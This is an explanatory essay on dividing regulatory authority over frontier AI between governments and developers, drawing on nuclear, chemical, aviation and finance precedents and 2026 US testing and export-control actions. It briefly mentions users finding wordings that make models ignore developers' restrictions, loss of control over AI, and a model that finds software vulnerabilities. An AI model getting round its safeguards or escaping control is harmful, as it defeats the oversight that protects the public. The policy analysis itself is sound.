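# Sharing regulatory authority over frontier AI between governments and companies, and industry opposition to it

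## Frontier AI and the ways to divide regulatory work

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Such a model learns from vast amounts of text, computer code and images, and people can use it for almost any task, from drafting a contract to finding flaws in software. Few companies can afford to train one. The best-known developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI and Meta, all American-owned. Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China also build large models. Many governments want rules for frontier AI but know less about it than the developers do, so much of the debate over regulation is about how governments and developers should divide the work.

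The case for regulation rests mainly on very large-scale harms. The think tank CSIS compared nine sets of rules and proposals up to June 2026 in *Toward a Federal Framework*. All the American bills among them cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that an AI system commits with little human control. Most also cover loss of control over the AI itself. The bills count a harm as catastrophic if it kills more than 50 or 100 people, depending on the bill, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The European Union's rules cover a wider range of harms, including mass manipulation and violations of rights.

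Experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield notes in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) that two of the three computer scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, think AI could threaten human existence and want governments to act now, while the third, Yann LeCun, finds the fear ridiculous. The cyber risk is less speculative. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own.

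An early blueprint for regulation came from Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The 24 authors worked at universities and think tanks, and also at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They defined frontier models as ones that *could* have dangerous capabilities, because a rule that waits for proof of danger arrives after release. Three difficulties, they argued, set these models apart from other software:

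- Dangerous abilities can appear without warning. Users kept finding new ones after release, for instance by simply asking a model to reason step by step.
- Safeguards fail. People find wordings that get a model to ignore its developer's restrictions.
- Models spread. In February 2023 Meta offered researchers its LLaMA model on application, and within a week users had posted it on several websites.

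Rules for particular uses of AI, such as medical devices or credit scoring, would therefore miss some of the worst risks. Anderljung and colleagues wanted regulation to apply to developers. They proposed a process for setting safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and enforcement ranging from voluntary certification to fines to licenses. They called self-regulation an important first step but doubted that it would be enough. They also thought licenses excessive for the models of 2023. American states have since adopted transparency requirements but not licensing. CSIS found that bills requiring developers to publish safety frameworks became law, while the most demanding proposals failed.

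### Three tasks and four arrangements

Any system of regulation has three tasks: writing the standard, checking whether companies comply, and punishing breaches. Four arrangements divide these tasks differently.

| Arrangement | Who writes the standard | Who checks compliance | Who punishes breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | Companies | Companies | Companies, with no special legal force |
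| Co-regulation | Companies or private bodies, often with government | Private bodies or companies, under public oversight | Often a private body first; the state holds power to step in |
| Enforced self-regulation (a form of co-regulation) | Each company, for itself | The company's own compliance staff; the state audits them | The state |
| Direct state regulation | Legislature or agency | Government inspectors | The state |

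The definitions come from older industries. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2018/1808*, on audiovisual media, describes self-regulation as companies and other groups adopting guidelines for themselves, then monitoring and enforcing them. Ofcom's *Identifying appropriate regulatory solutions* (2008) similarly defines self-regulation in British communications as a scheme that no public body formally oversees and no special law backs, although general legal obligations may still apply. The voluntary safety pact that President Trump asked AI companies to join in September 2026 belongs in this category.

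Self-regulation is weakest at verification. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern models while they run for users, compares four scenarios and rates self-regulation the least helpful. Three of the measures it studies cannot work under pure self-regulation because they need a trusted outside verifier. Punishment is also weak because it depends on reputation, contracts and pressure from other companies. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) states that an agreement among the frontier laboratories does not bind them.

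Co-regulation schemes vary widely, but all have a legal link to the state, and most include a backstop power that lets the state impose stricter rules or sanctions if the scheme fails. The EU's AI Act is a current example. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the Act as combining industry self-regulation with public enforcement, and notes how much discretion providers keep in interpreting their duties. "Self-regulation" here refers only to the industry's part of the arrangement. The Act as a whole is co-regulation because public authorities can enforce those duties.

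The criminologist John Braithwaite worked out the third arrangement in detail in *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982). Under his proposal, the government compels each company to write rules for its own circumstances. After citizens' groups have had a chance to comment, an agency approves the rules or sends them back as too weak. Violating the approved rules is against the law. The company sets up an independent compliance group to do most of the inspecting, and government inspectors check that the group really is independent and tough. If managers overrule the group, its director must report this to the agency or face criminal liability. Braithwaite kept direct government inspection for firms too small to afford a compliance group.

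### One promise in three legal forms

The example of an invented developer, Tarn, illustrates how the ways to divide regulatory work differ. Tarn promises to have outside biologists test every model before release to see whether it helps a novice make a dangerous virus, and to withhold any model that does.

Tarn first publishes the promise as a blog post. This is self-regulation, because Tarn wrote the rule, judges whether the tests were good enough, and can delete the post. The post gives officials no right to see the biologists' results. General law still applies, so a court might find deception if Tarn falsely told customers that the tests had taken place. But the wrong would be the false statement, not the release of an untested model, which would break no law on frontier AI.

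Next, suppose a legislature makes every developer file its safety promises with an agency. Hadfield proposes a registry in which developers would tell the government, in confidence, how they trained a model, what tests they ran and what risks they know of. A law like that would penalize Tarn for a false or incomplete filing, but Tarn could still skip the biologists as long as it admitted doing so. If the law also requires Tarn to follow what it filed, releasing an untested model is itself a violation, and the arrangement becomes enforced self-regulation. California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models both build on documents that developers write. Tarn still chooses what its document says, however, and can file a weaker one next year unless an agency has to approve it, as in Braithwaite's model.

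Finally, the state forbids the release of a frontier model without a license and makes the biologists' tests a condition of getting one. This is direct state regulation, even if the condition copies the old blog post word for word, because the agency now decides what the words require and Tarn cannot amend them. The license also shifts the burden of proof to Tarn, which must show before release that it has met the rules. Under the filed document, the state had to show after the event that Tarn had broken them. Anderljung and colleagues compared such a license to drug approval. They also considered licensing the training of models, since a thief can steal a model before its release. A licensing agency can impose a heavier sanction than a fine by revoking the license and taking the product off the market.

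### The information gap

Each of these arrangements needs people who know enough to run it, and most people with that knowledge of frontier AI work for developers. Regulators faced this problem long before frontier AI. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) explains that a regulator has to find out how large a harm is, what causes it, what could reduce it and what each remedy would cost. When Firestone tires began to blow out, American road-safety officials had to learn how much heat, underinflation, tire design and vehicle design each contributed. The best source of such facts is often the company that the regulator wants to regulate, which has good reason to share favorable information and withhold the rest.

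Hadfield argues that AI makes this worse. A safety agency can buy a car and crash it, and can predict much of the result from public science. No comparable science predicts how a frontier model will behave, and developers treat their methods for building the most advanced models as trade secrets. Outsiders can send test questions to a model over the internet, but they can't tell from the answers how often real users ask such things, which hidden filters shaped the answers, or whether the developer changed the model the following week.

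Agencies are also short of staff and money. In the United States, frontier models are tested by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. It has access to models before release because developers have agreed to provide it. CSIS lists agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In June 2026, a House committee advanced a bill to establish the center in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

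Public participation can also slow regulation. In 1973, according to figures Braithwaite cites, the US Atomic Energy Commission took six months on average to approve a construction permit for a nuclear plant if only the applicant took part, and 29 months if an outside party intervened with full standing. Anderljung and colleagues noted that rivals commonly reproduced or improved on a newly announced AI result within one or two years. An agency that consults the public properly could finish its rule for one generation of models after the next has arrived.

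President Biden's 2023 executive order told developers of the largest models to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to draw dangerous behavior out of a model. The order did not specify which tests to run. Hadfield argues that governments could not have specified them, because the methods were improvised and kept changing.

### The argument for sharing authority

The argument for giving developers part of the regulatory work has three premises:

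1. The state lacks the knowledge to write and check rules for frontier AI alone.
2. Developers have that knowledge.
3. Developers will use it for the public if the law makes them.

If all three hold, the law should let developers do some of the rule-writing and checking, and reserve the power to inspect and punish for the state.

The first premise is true today, but parts of it could change. A legislature could fund more expertise by raising CAISI's budget. Money alone would not give the government access to developers' records, but a legal duty to disclose could. The missing science that Hadfield points to is a harder problem, because no government can hire people with knowledge that does not yet exist.

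That point also limits the second premise. Braithwaite's evidence for it came from industries with settled methods. At one Australian drug plant, three inspectors from the parent company arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed more than a week, while the government sent one inspector for one day a year, with notice. The company's inspectors were better trained and knew where to look. AI developers have a similar advantage over outsiders, but they don't fully understand their own products. Years after GPT-3's release, a user discovered that a meaningless string of letters made it malfunction. A developer that writes its own safety rules can leave out dangers it hasn't found yet.

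The third premise is the disputed one. Braithwaite, who favored sharing the work, wrote that companies may be more capable of regulating themselves but are "not necessarily more willing". In Braithwaite's view, a voluntary program will stop violations that cost the company money, some that cost it nothing, and even a few profitable ones, to maintain discipline among employees. Otherwise, managers will commonly ignore its recommendations. The third premise therefore depends on the words "if the law makes them", which puts it in tension with the first premise. The state can't make a developer comply unless it notices violations, and its trouble noticing them was the reason for sharing the work.

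Supporters reply that the state need not understand everything a developer understands if it can punish the people who do for withholding what they know. Braithwaite's compliance director, who risks prosecution for hiding a dispute with management, serves this purpose, as do Hadfield's penalties for false or incomplete disclosure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls this approach "trust but verify". These measures seem workable when the company has a record of the damaging fact, but they do much less when it has avoided running the test that would reveal it.

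Another objection is that, even if all three premises are true, knowing how a model behaves does not entitle anyone to decide how much risk the public should bear. Hadfield complains that governments have left that decision largely to companies and industry-led standards bodies. A shared system can meet this objection if elected officials set the acceptable level of risk and leave companies to work out how to stay below it, but not if the company that writes a test also decides what counts as passing.

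The strength of the third premise also depends on how far a company's interests diverge from the public's. In *Media convergence*, the UK Parliament's Communications Committee judged that co-regulation works less well when those interests conflict strongly, though it usually still works better than self-regulation because participants know that a backstop body can impose sanctions. Where the interests clearly diverge, the committee thought statutory regulation was usually the most effective. In 2008, Ofcom listed as a success a code that restricted young people's access to unsuitable content on mobile phones, and credited the result partly to mobile operators wanting the same thing as the public. A developer racing its rivals to release a model has less reason to welcome a test that might delay the release.

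## Conditions under which shared regulation has worked

A regulator that shares work with companies has to decide how far to trust them. Trust costs less than strict policing and leaves room for solutions the rules didn't anticipate, but a dishonest company will take advantage of it. Strict policing catches more cheating, but it can turn honest companies into opponents who do only the legal minimum. Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) combines the two approaches. The regulator starts with trust, then bases its next steps on the company's conduct.

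### Persuasion first, sanctions later

Responsive regulation is usually drawn as a pyramid. At the base, where most cases should end, an inspector explains a problem and asks the company to fix it. If the company refuses, the regulator sends a warning letter, then seeks a civil penalty, then a criminal one, and finally suspends or revokes the company's license. If the company starts to comply, the regulator moves back down the pyramid. Braithwaite describes a presumption in favor of trying the lower steps first, which are cheaper and less coercive, and moving up only when they fail.

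A regulator needs several enforcement options, ranging from gentle to harsh. An agency that can only close a factory will rarely do so over a missing safety record, and the factory's managers know that. A modest fine is a more credible threat. But the gentle options also depend on the harsh ones, because a manager who can refuse a polite request without consequences has little reason to agree to it.

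Ayres and Braithwaite drew a second pyramid for whole industries, with self-regulation at the base, enforced self-regulation above it, and direct state regulation at the top. On this view, an industry might move through these stages. The state lets companies regulate themselves and takes back control if they abuse the privilege.

In *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, Mascini (2013) argues that Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid became so popular that it overshadowed the rest of their theory. Inspectors liked it because it endorsed their professional discretion. Mascini thinks scholars then neglected the normative questions about regulating capitalist economies that had been central to the theory.

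### The repeated enforcement game

The logic of trusting first and punishing later comes from game theory. Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, treated enforcement as a repeated game between one company and one regulator.

Scholz began with two pollution disputes in California. In one district, a manufacturer persuaded the agency to let it change its production methods instead of installing the scrubber the law required. The change cut emissions more than a scrubber would have, at much lower cost. In another district, a company fought a similar rule in court for years, then installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed and ran it as little as it could. Scholz's illustrative figures were 100 tons of pollution avoided for $2 million a year in the first case, and at best 75 tons for $3 million in the second.

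Both sides gained from cooperating, but each had reason to fear the other. The agency did not know how accurate the company's figures were, and the company could spend heavily on new methods and then be told to buy the scrubber anyway. So the company sent formal letters about its progress, and the agency would discuss them only unofficially, by telephone.

Simple numbers show the company's problem. Its payoff in each round depends on what both sides do:

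| | Regulator cooperates | Regulator punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Company complies | 3 | −1 |
| Company cheats | 5 | 1 |

If the company and the regulator meet only once, the company should cheat, because it gets 5 instead of 3 from a trusting regulator and 1 instead of −1 from a harsh one. If they meet repeatedly, the company should cooperate if the regulator plays "tit for tat", which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the company's previous move.

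Let *w* be the weight that the company gives to the next round compared with this one. A company that always complies earns 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + …, or 3/(1 − *w*). A company that always cheats earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Both totals are 6 when *w* is 0.5, and complying earns more when *w* is higher. Scholz estimated *w* at 0.8 for an ordinary industrial company of the time, which gives totals of 15 for complying and 9 for cheating.

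The company could also alternate by cheating, complying for one round while the regulator punishes it, then cheating again. The table gives complying under punishment a payoff of −1. If that payoff were 0, alternating would be more attractive and the threshold would rise from one-half to two-thirds. A regulator that forgives must therefore penalize the company before resuming cooperation.

Shared regulation can work even if companies are not public-spirited, though some are. Scholz cites Chester Bowles, who worked at the American price-control office during the Second World War. From that experience, Bowles thought that about 20 percent of companies would obey any rule, 5 percent would always disobey, and the other 75 percent would probably obey as long as the threat to punish the 5 percent was convincing.

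### What breaks cooperation

In Scholz's basic model, the regulator learns at the end of each round what the company did, but real regulators often don't. Suppose the regulator notices cheating with probability *q* in any round and punishes forever after noticing it. The value *V* of cheating is then 5 + *w*[*q*/(1 − *w*) + (1 − *q*)*V*], and complying is at least as good for the company only if *w* is at least 1/(1 + *q*). If detection is certain, this threshold is the familiar 0.5. It rises to 0.8, Scholz's estimate of *w* for an ordinary company, if the chance of detection is one in four, and to 0.91 if the chance is one in ten. A regulator with ample power to punish can therefore fail to deter cheating if it is unlikely to notice it. Many workplace-safety inspectors told researchers that a company they had trusted had used their relaxed visits to hide violations.

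Companies also have more reason to cheat when they expect the arrangement to end soon. Scholz's *w* combines the ordinary discount on future money with the company's estimate of the chance of another round. If a company with a weight of 0.8 was certain of another round but now thinks the chance is 50%, its weight drops to 0.4 and it should cheat. If it believes the current round is the last, *w* is zero.

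The threat of punishment can also be empty. Scholz says that lax prosecutors, lenient courts and the prospect of political rescue encourage evasion. If they raise the payoff for evading while being punished from 1 to 3, a company that gets caught is no worse off than one that complied all along, and punishment will not deter it, however much it values future payoffs.

Regulators can also destroy cooperation. After a well-publicized disaster, an agency under pressure may crack down on every company, including those that behaved well, and teach them that good behavior goes unrewarded. Punishment may also fail to have its intended effect. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) proposes that punishment works better where the regulator has built the capacity to bring the law and people's moral views into agreement.

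The payoffs in the game are invented, so it can only show which conditions to look for. Older industries give some idea of whether those conditions matter in practice.

### A credible backstop: nuclear power

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within months, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling later studied INPO as a possible model for oil drilling. Teams of about 20 people, some on loan from other operators, inspected each site every two years. A full inspection took five or six weeks, including two on site.

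INPO graded each plant from 1 (best) to 5 and read out the grades to the chief executives of all the operators in a private room. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a 5 meant a shutdown. Better grades also brought lower premiums from the industry's mutual insurer, which required operators to belong to INPO or show that they had equivalent oversight.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) relied on pressure from other companies, but a government regulator backed it. From December 1984, INPO inspectors reported pervasive safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where employees were sleeping on the job. The utility's leaders kept their posts until 1988, when INPO helped force them out after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had ordered the plant to shut down. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000),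 a study of the chemical industry, cites a description of the NRC's role as the "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

INPO described its current rules in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. If a member will not fix a serious safety problem, INPO takes the matter to its chief executive, then to its board of directors, and can suspend its membership as a last resort. If INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules and the operator has not reported it, INPO must make sure the NRC finds out. INPO has 22 members and a budget of about $110 million, eleven times what CAISI gets to test AI models.

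INPO reports that the typical plant now runs at more than 93 percent of its capability, and that radiation doses and industrial accidents are near record lows. INPO has a plausible mechanism for producing this good record, but it is hard to tell how much of the record is its doing. Every American operator joined, so there are no outsiders for comparison, and operators also had a financial reason to run their plants reliably.

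Other cases are cautionary. The oil-spill commission describes how American power companies avoided federal rules on coal ash by adopting a voluntary plan, after which the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

The government backstop to the nuclear industry's self-regulation is changing. In March 2026 the NRC voted for changes that, with earlier and proposed ones, cut its routine inspection hours by 38 percent, according to its *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The agency argued that decades of good performance justified the cut. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) credits INPO, among others, with that performance. The Union of Concerned Scientists has objected to replacing even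 some of the NRC's engineering inspections with self-assessments, because government inspectors find hidden defects that the rest of the routine program does not readily reveal. The NRC can still punish violations as severely as before, but it may notice fewer of them.

### Visible breaches and expulsion: chemicals

The chemical industry allows a better test, because some companies joined its program and others did not. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged the whole industry's reputation. Five years later the main American trade association launched Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it. The program's codes contained more than 100 management practices on pollution, safety and dealings with neighbors.

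Members graded their own progress each year, and their chief executives signed the results. The codes required continuing reductions in waste but didn't specify how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had expelled nobody by the time of King and Lenox's study.

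King and Lenox compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, using emissions that American plants had to report to the government. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies, and 130 of those companies were in the program in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each plant's emissions were above or below that level.

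Companies that were dirtier than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. Members improved no faster than non-members. In the simpler statistical models they improved more slowly, though this difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. Meanwhile, the industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. The association could have cited that fall as a success, and only the comparison with non-members shows why that would have been wrong.

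The companies that joined may have been those that found pollution hardest to cut. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to remove this bias using data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. A company joins as a whole, so political pressure over a plant in New Jersey may push its owner into the program but should not by itself reduce pollution at the same owner's plant in Louisiana. They used such pressures to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining, and found no reduction in pollution from membership. In several versions of the analysis, members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted air pollution by 7 to 9 percent relative to comparable plants, and the published version of the study puts the increase at 15.9 percent.

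The oil-spill commission viewed Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, more favorably. It cited an analysis that credited the program's success to executives who used industry meetings to press lagging companies to improve. The emissions data give little support to that view. INPO, the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, also relied on embarrassment, but nuclear executives had to answer for grades given by inspectors, while chemical executives graded themselves.

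### Checkers who do not answer to the company: Boeing

The chemical association began requiring its members to obtain third-party certification in 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third‐Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Outside checks evidently do not help much if failing them has no serious consequences, or if they cover something other than the harm.

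The opposite arrangement, which gives real legal power to checkers inside the company, failed more dramatically at Boeing. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long relied on manufacturers' employees to help certify aircraft, and flying became very safe over the same decades. The FAA used to appoint individual engineers and deal with them directly. From 2009, Boeing ran its own certification unit, chose the people in it, and managed them while they acted for the government.

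The 737 MAX was certified under this system. Its new software, MCAS, could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

A US House committee reported in September 2020 that, in a simulator test years before the crashes, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react when the software switched on unexpectedly, and had described the result as catastrophic. Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey of these representatives, 39 percent reported undue pressure and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they complained.

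Delegation was only part of the problem. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS while the agency was deciding what training airline pilots needed. The FAA made that decision itself, but got it wrong because it relied on Boeing for the facts. Independent certifiers might have been deceived too, though they would have had less to lose by asking difficult questions.

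A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the people a manufacturer picks for its certification unit, and managers who interfere with their work risk a civil penalty. Proposals for independent verification organizations (IVOs) in AI go further by putting the checkers outside the company.

### State supervision of the private body: FINRA

A private regulator with power over companies also needs oversight. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a non-profit membership organization, oversees thousands of American brokerage firms. It writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine them or expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves most of FINRA's rules, can change them, and hears appeals against its penalties. In *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman use FINRA as a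 model for AI and argue that only government can license a private overseer or revoke its license.

An SEC program that lacked such supervision failed. According to the oil-spill commission, the SEC began the voluntary program in 2004 and left the largest investment banks to assess their own risks. Banks such as Bear Stearns badly underestimated how much a fall in house prices would hurt them. In 2008 the SEC's chairman ended the program and called it "fundamentally flawed".

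American courts also limit how much public power a private body can hold. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later it accepted a revised scheme in which producers proposed prices and a government commission decided. Under the resulting rule, a private body may help a government agency but must remain subordinate to it.

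Courts are still deciding how much control a government agency must have over a private regulator. When FINRA tried to expel Alpine Securities through a fast-track procedure, a federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that it probably could not do so before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The ruling was preliminary, and it let FINRA's hearing go ahead. In 2022, another appeals court struck down the powers of a private horse racing authority, which Congress had created in 2020, because the agency supervising it had too little control over its rules. Congress then gave the agency power to rewrite those rules, but appeals courts disagreed about whether the authority's enforcement powers were still too independent. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told them to reconsider. Days earlier, it had upheld a telephone subsidy fund in which a private company does the calculations and a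 federal agency has the final say.

For a private AI regulator in the United States, state supervision is thus a legal safeguard as well as a practical one. It can slow enforcement, however, because expulsion, the sanction that Responsible Care never used, may have to wait for a government agency's review.

### The public's place

In all four industries, companies bargain mostly with the state, and the people who live near the plant or fly in the plane are largely absent. INPO's board consists of its own chief executive and executives of its members. INPO keeps its reports on individual plants confidential, on the grounds that employees would otherwise stop speaking frankly.

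*Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues against excluding the public from decisions about AI. It uses "co-governance" to mean that ordinary people hold part of the decision-making power, help set the agenda, and stay involved over months or years, which is different from co-regulation. A request for public comments, such as the one on openly available AI models that drew 332 responses in 2024, does not meet that standard. The chapter's main example is Porto Alegre in Brazil, where more than 14,000 residents a year took part in meetings that decided how to spend over a tenth of the city's budget. Corruption and the capture of officials by special interests both fell.

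This example is encouraging, but few people know how to test whether a model can help someone make bioweapons, whereas residents know which of their streets need paving. Meetings like these are better suited to choosing an acceptable level of risk than to designing the tests.

In *Tripartism* (1991), Ayres and Braithwaite pointed out that the close, repeated dealings that let a regulator and a company cooperate also make it easier for the company to capture the regulator. The usual remedies, such as rotating inspectors and limiting their discretion, also damage cooperation. Ayres and Braithwaite instead proposed giving a public-interest group a formal place in the process, an approach that fits more easily into a technical system. The group would have the same information as the regulator, sit in on the negotiations, and be able to bring a case itself if the regulator was too lenient.

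The proposal has practical difficulties, several of which it acknowledges. Someone has to choose the group, and the proposal discusses letting voters decide through party platforms or giving every citizen a voucher to spend on the group of their choice. Funding is also a problem. An Australian consumer federation could afford to sit on only about 50 standards committees at a time, though according to the proposal, the mere possibility that it might turn up kept the other committees more honest. The proposal also describes its case as "purely theoretical".

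Industry can take away a seat it provides for the public. A member who served for seven years on the American chemical association's Public Advisory Panel recalls in *Environmental Ethics* that the panel was abolished in 2000 and its successor in 2006. The law has to guarantee the seat if it is to survive a disagreement. INPO's concern about frankness also remains. A workable compromise might let the public's representatives read confidential reports under a duty of secrecy while the regulator publishes the overall results.

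### Where frontier AI differs

Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has so few companies that their chief executives would fit in one room, as those of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations' (INPO) member companies do. A disaster at one AI developer would also hurt the reputation of all of them. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reports that the oil-spill commission saw this kind of shared risk as a reason why a body like INPO could work for the oil industry.

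Frontier AI resembles nuclear power less closely in other respects. Nuclear operators cannot run a plant without the government's permission, but American law does not require a license to release a frontier model, so the sanction at the top of the pyramid, revoking a license, is unavailable. King and Lenox also note that government regulation reduced economic competition among nuclear utilities, which made it easier for them to help one another. AI developers compete for the same customers, and sharing a safety lesson may reveal to rivals how a developer built its model.

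Competition also changes the payoffs. Suppose skipping a test lets a developer reach the market first, which raises the payoff from skipping it from 5 to 20. Against a regulator that never forgives, complying is now the better choice only if the developer gives the next round a weight of at least about 0.89. Against tit for tat, no weight is high enough, because the developer can cheat, accept a round of punishment and cheat again. Forgiveness works when the gains from cheating are modest. If a developer expects to win an entire market, the regulator would have to take away the gain itself, for instance by ordering the model off sale.

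The speed of change in AI makes cheating harder to detect. INPO's inspectors return to a reactor every two years and find it largely unchanged, but in that time an AI developer's rivals may have matched or overtaken its best model. The chemical studies needed about a decade of emissions data, which existed only because the law required factories to report them. King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI developers have no comparable public register of dangerous behavior, so a weak safety program could look successful for years.

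The hardest problem is harm that may happen only once. Under tit for tat, the regulator responds only after the company has cheated, which is tolerable for an extra 50 tons of pollution but not for a model that helps someone start a pandemic. A regulator can still use the repeated game if it punishes lapses that come before a disaster, such as a skipped test, a false report or a late warning. These happen often enough for a company to learn from the response, and most do no harm by themselves. For the few dangers where even one failure would be intolerable, the regulator would have to start near the top of the pyramid and demand proof of safety before release. Ayres and Braithwaite's preference for persuasion is only a presumption, and it was easier to follow in industries that could survive their first serious accident. The Three Mile Island accident wrecked a reactor but killed no one directly,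 and the operators had time to reform.

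## Voluntary agreements between the White House and AI companies

American federal law does not require developers to prove that a frontier model is safe, or to show it to the government, before releasing it. In 2026 the Trump administration tried to close part of that gap through agreements with companies. It announced a voluntary testing program for developers, and in September six companies signed a one-page safety accord with the president.

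Neither arrangement has legal force, so neither counts as co-regulation. But the administration held up models from Anthropic and OpenAI that same summer, and companies that saw this happen may not treat the government's next request as optional, even if it has no legal force.

The government was already testing unreleased models under CAISI's agreements with developers. The first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI can test a model and tell the developer what it found, but it cannot stop the model's release.

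### The executive order of June 2

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. The order's testing program covers hacking but not other large-scale dangers, such as biological weapons.

The order gave federal agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, set the capability threshold for a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary program with the developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines which models meet that threshold.

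Suppose Tarn, the invented developer, wants to give a new model to a few banks and hospitals on October 1, some weeks before releasing it to the public. Under the order, Tarn can ask the government whether the model is covered. If it is, Tarn can give officials access as early as September 1, 30 days before the banks and hospitals get it, and can work with the officials to choose the early users. The 30 days are counted back from the first release to these "trusted partners", although some press accounts count them from the public release. If the NSA discovers on September 20 that the model can break into power stations, it can warn Tarn, but the order gives it no power to delay the release.

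Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause only prevents officials from relying on this part of the order to impose such a requirement. They can still use any power they have from other sources.

The companies had an interest in a short window, and the final order's window was shorter than the one in an earlier draft. Trump pulled that draft on May 21, reportedly because he thought it would hold American developers back against Chinese ones, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days. Some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR. Industry pressure may have shortened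 the window, but *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reported that the draft was otherwise nearly identical to the final order.

Ropes & Gray, a law firm that advises AI companies, pointed out that under the order an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian standards body, would decide which models are covered. Because the criteria are secret, a developer may not know in advance whether its model is covered, and the public cannot comment on them. The firm also warned that voluntary programs tend to become an expected standard once most of an industry has joined. Arnold & Porter, another such firm, noted that the order does not specify what happens to a developer that stays out.

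### The releases that Washington held up

Anthropic's Fable was the public version of Mythos, a model the company had restricted in April. By mid-June, less than two weeks after Trump signed the order, the administration had put export controls on Fable, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). Officials feared that foreign adversaries would use the model to attack American companies and infrastructure. The abrupt ban forced Anthropic to disable its new models. By early August, the White House had also told OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6.

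The action against Anthropic has the clearer legal basis. Export controls are binding law and rest mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department forbid a company to send a technology abroad without a license. Violators face fines and even prison. Such a control doesn't formally ban a release at home, but it can come close for a model that anyone can use over the internet, because the developer can't easily tell which users are foreign. A developer might argue in court that a foreigner who types questions into a model running on American computers has not received any technology, but it would risk those penalties if it lost.

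It is unclear what legal authority, if any, the government had for its instruction to OpenAI. The authority can't have come from the June order, given section 3(c). The instruction may have been only a request, but OpenAI had just seen the government shut down a rival's product, so a request from the same officials would have carried weight whatever its legal basis.

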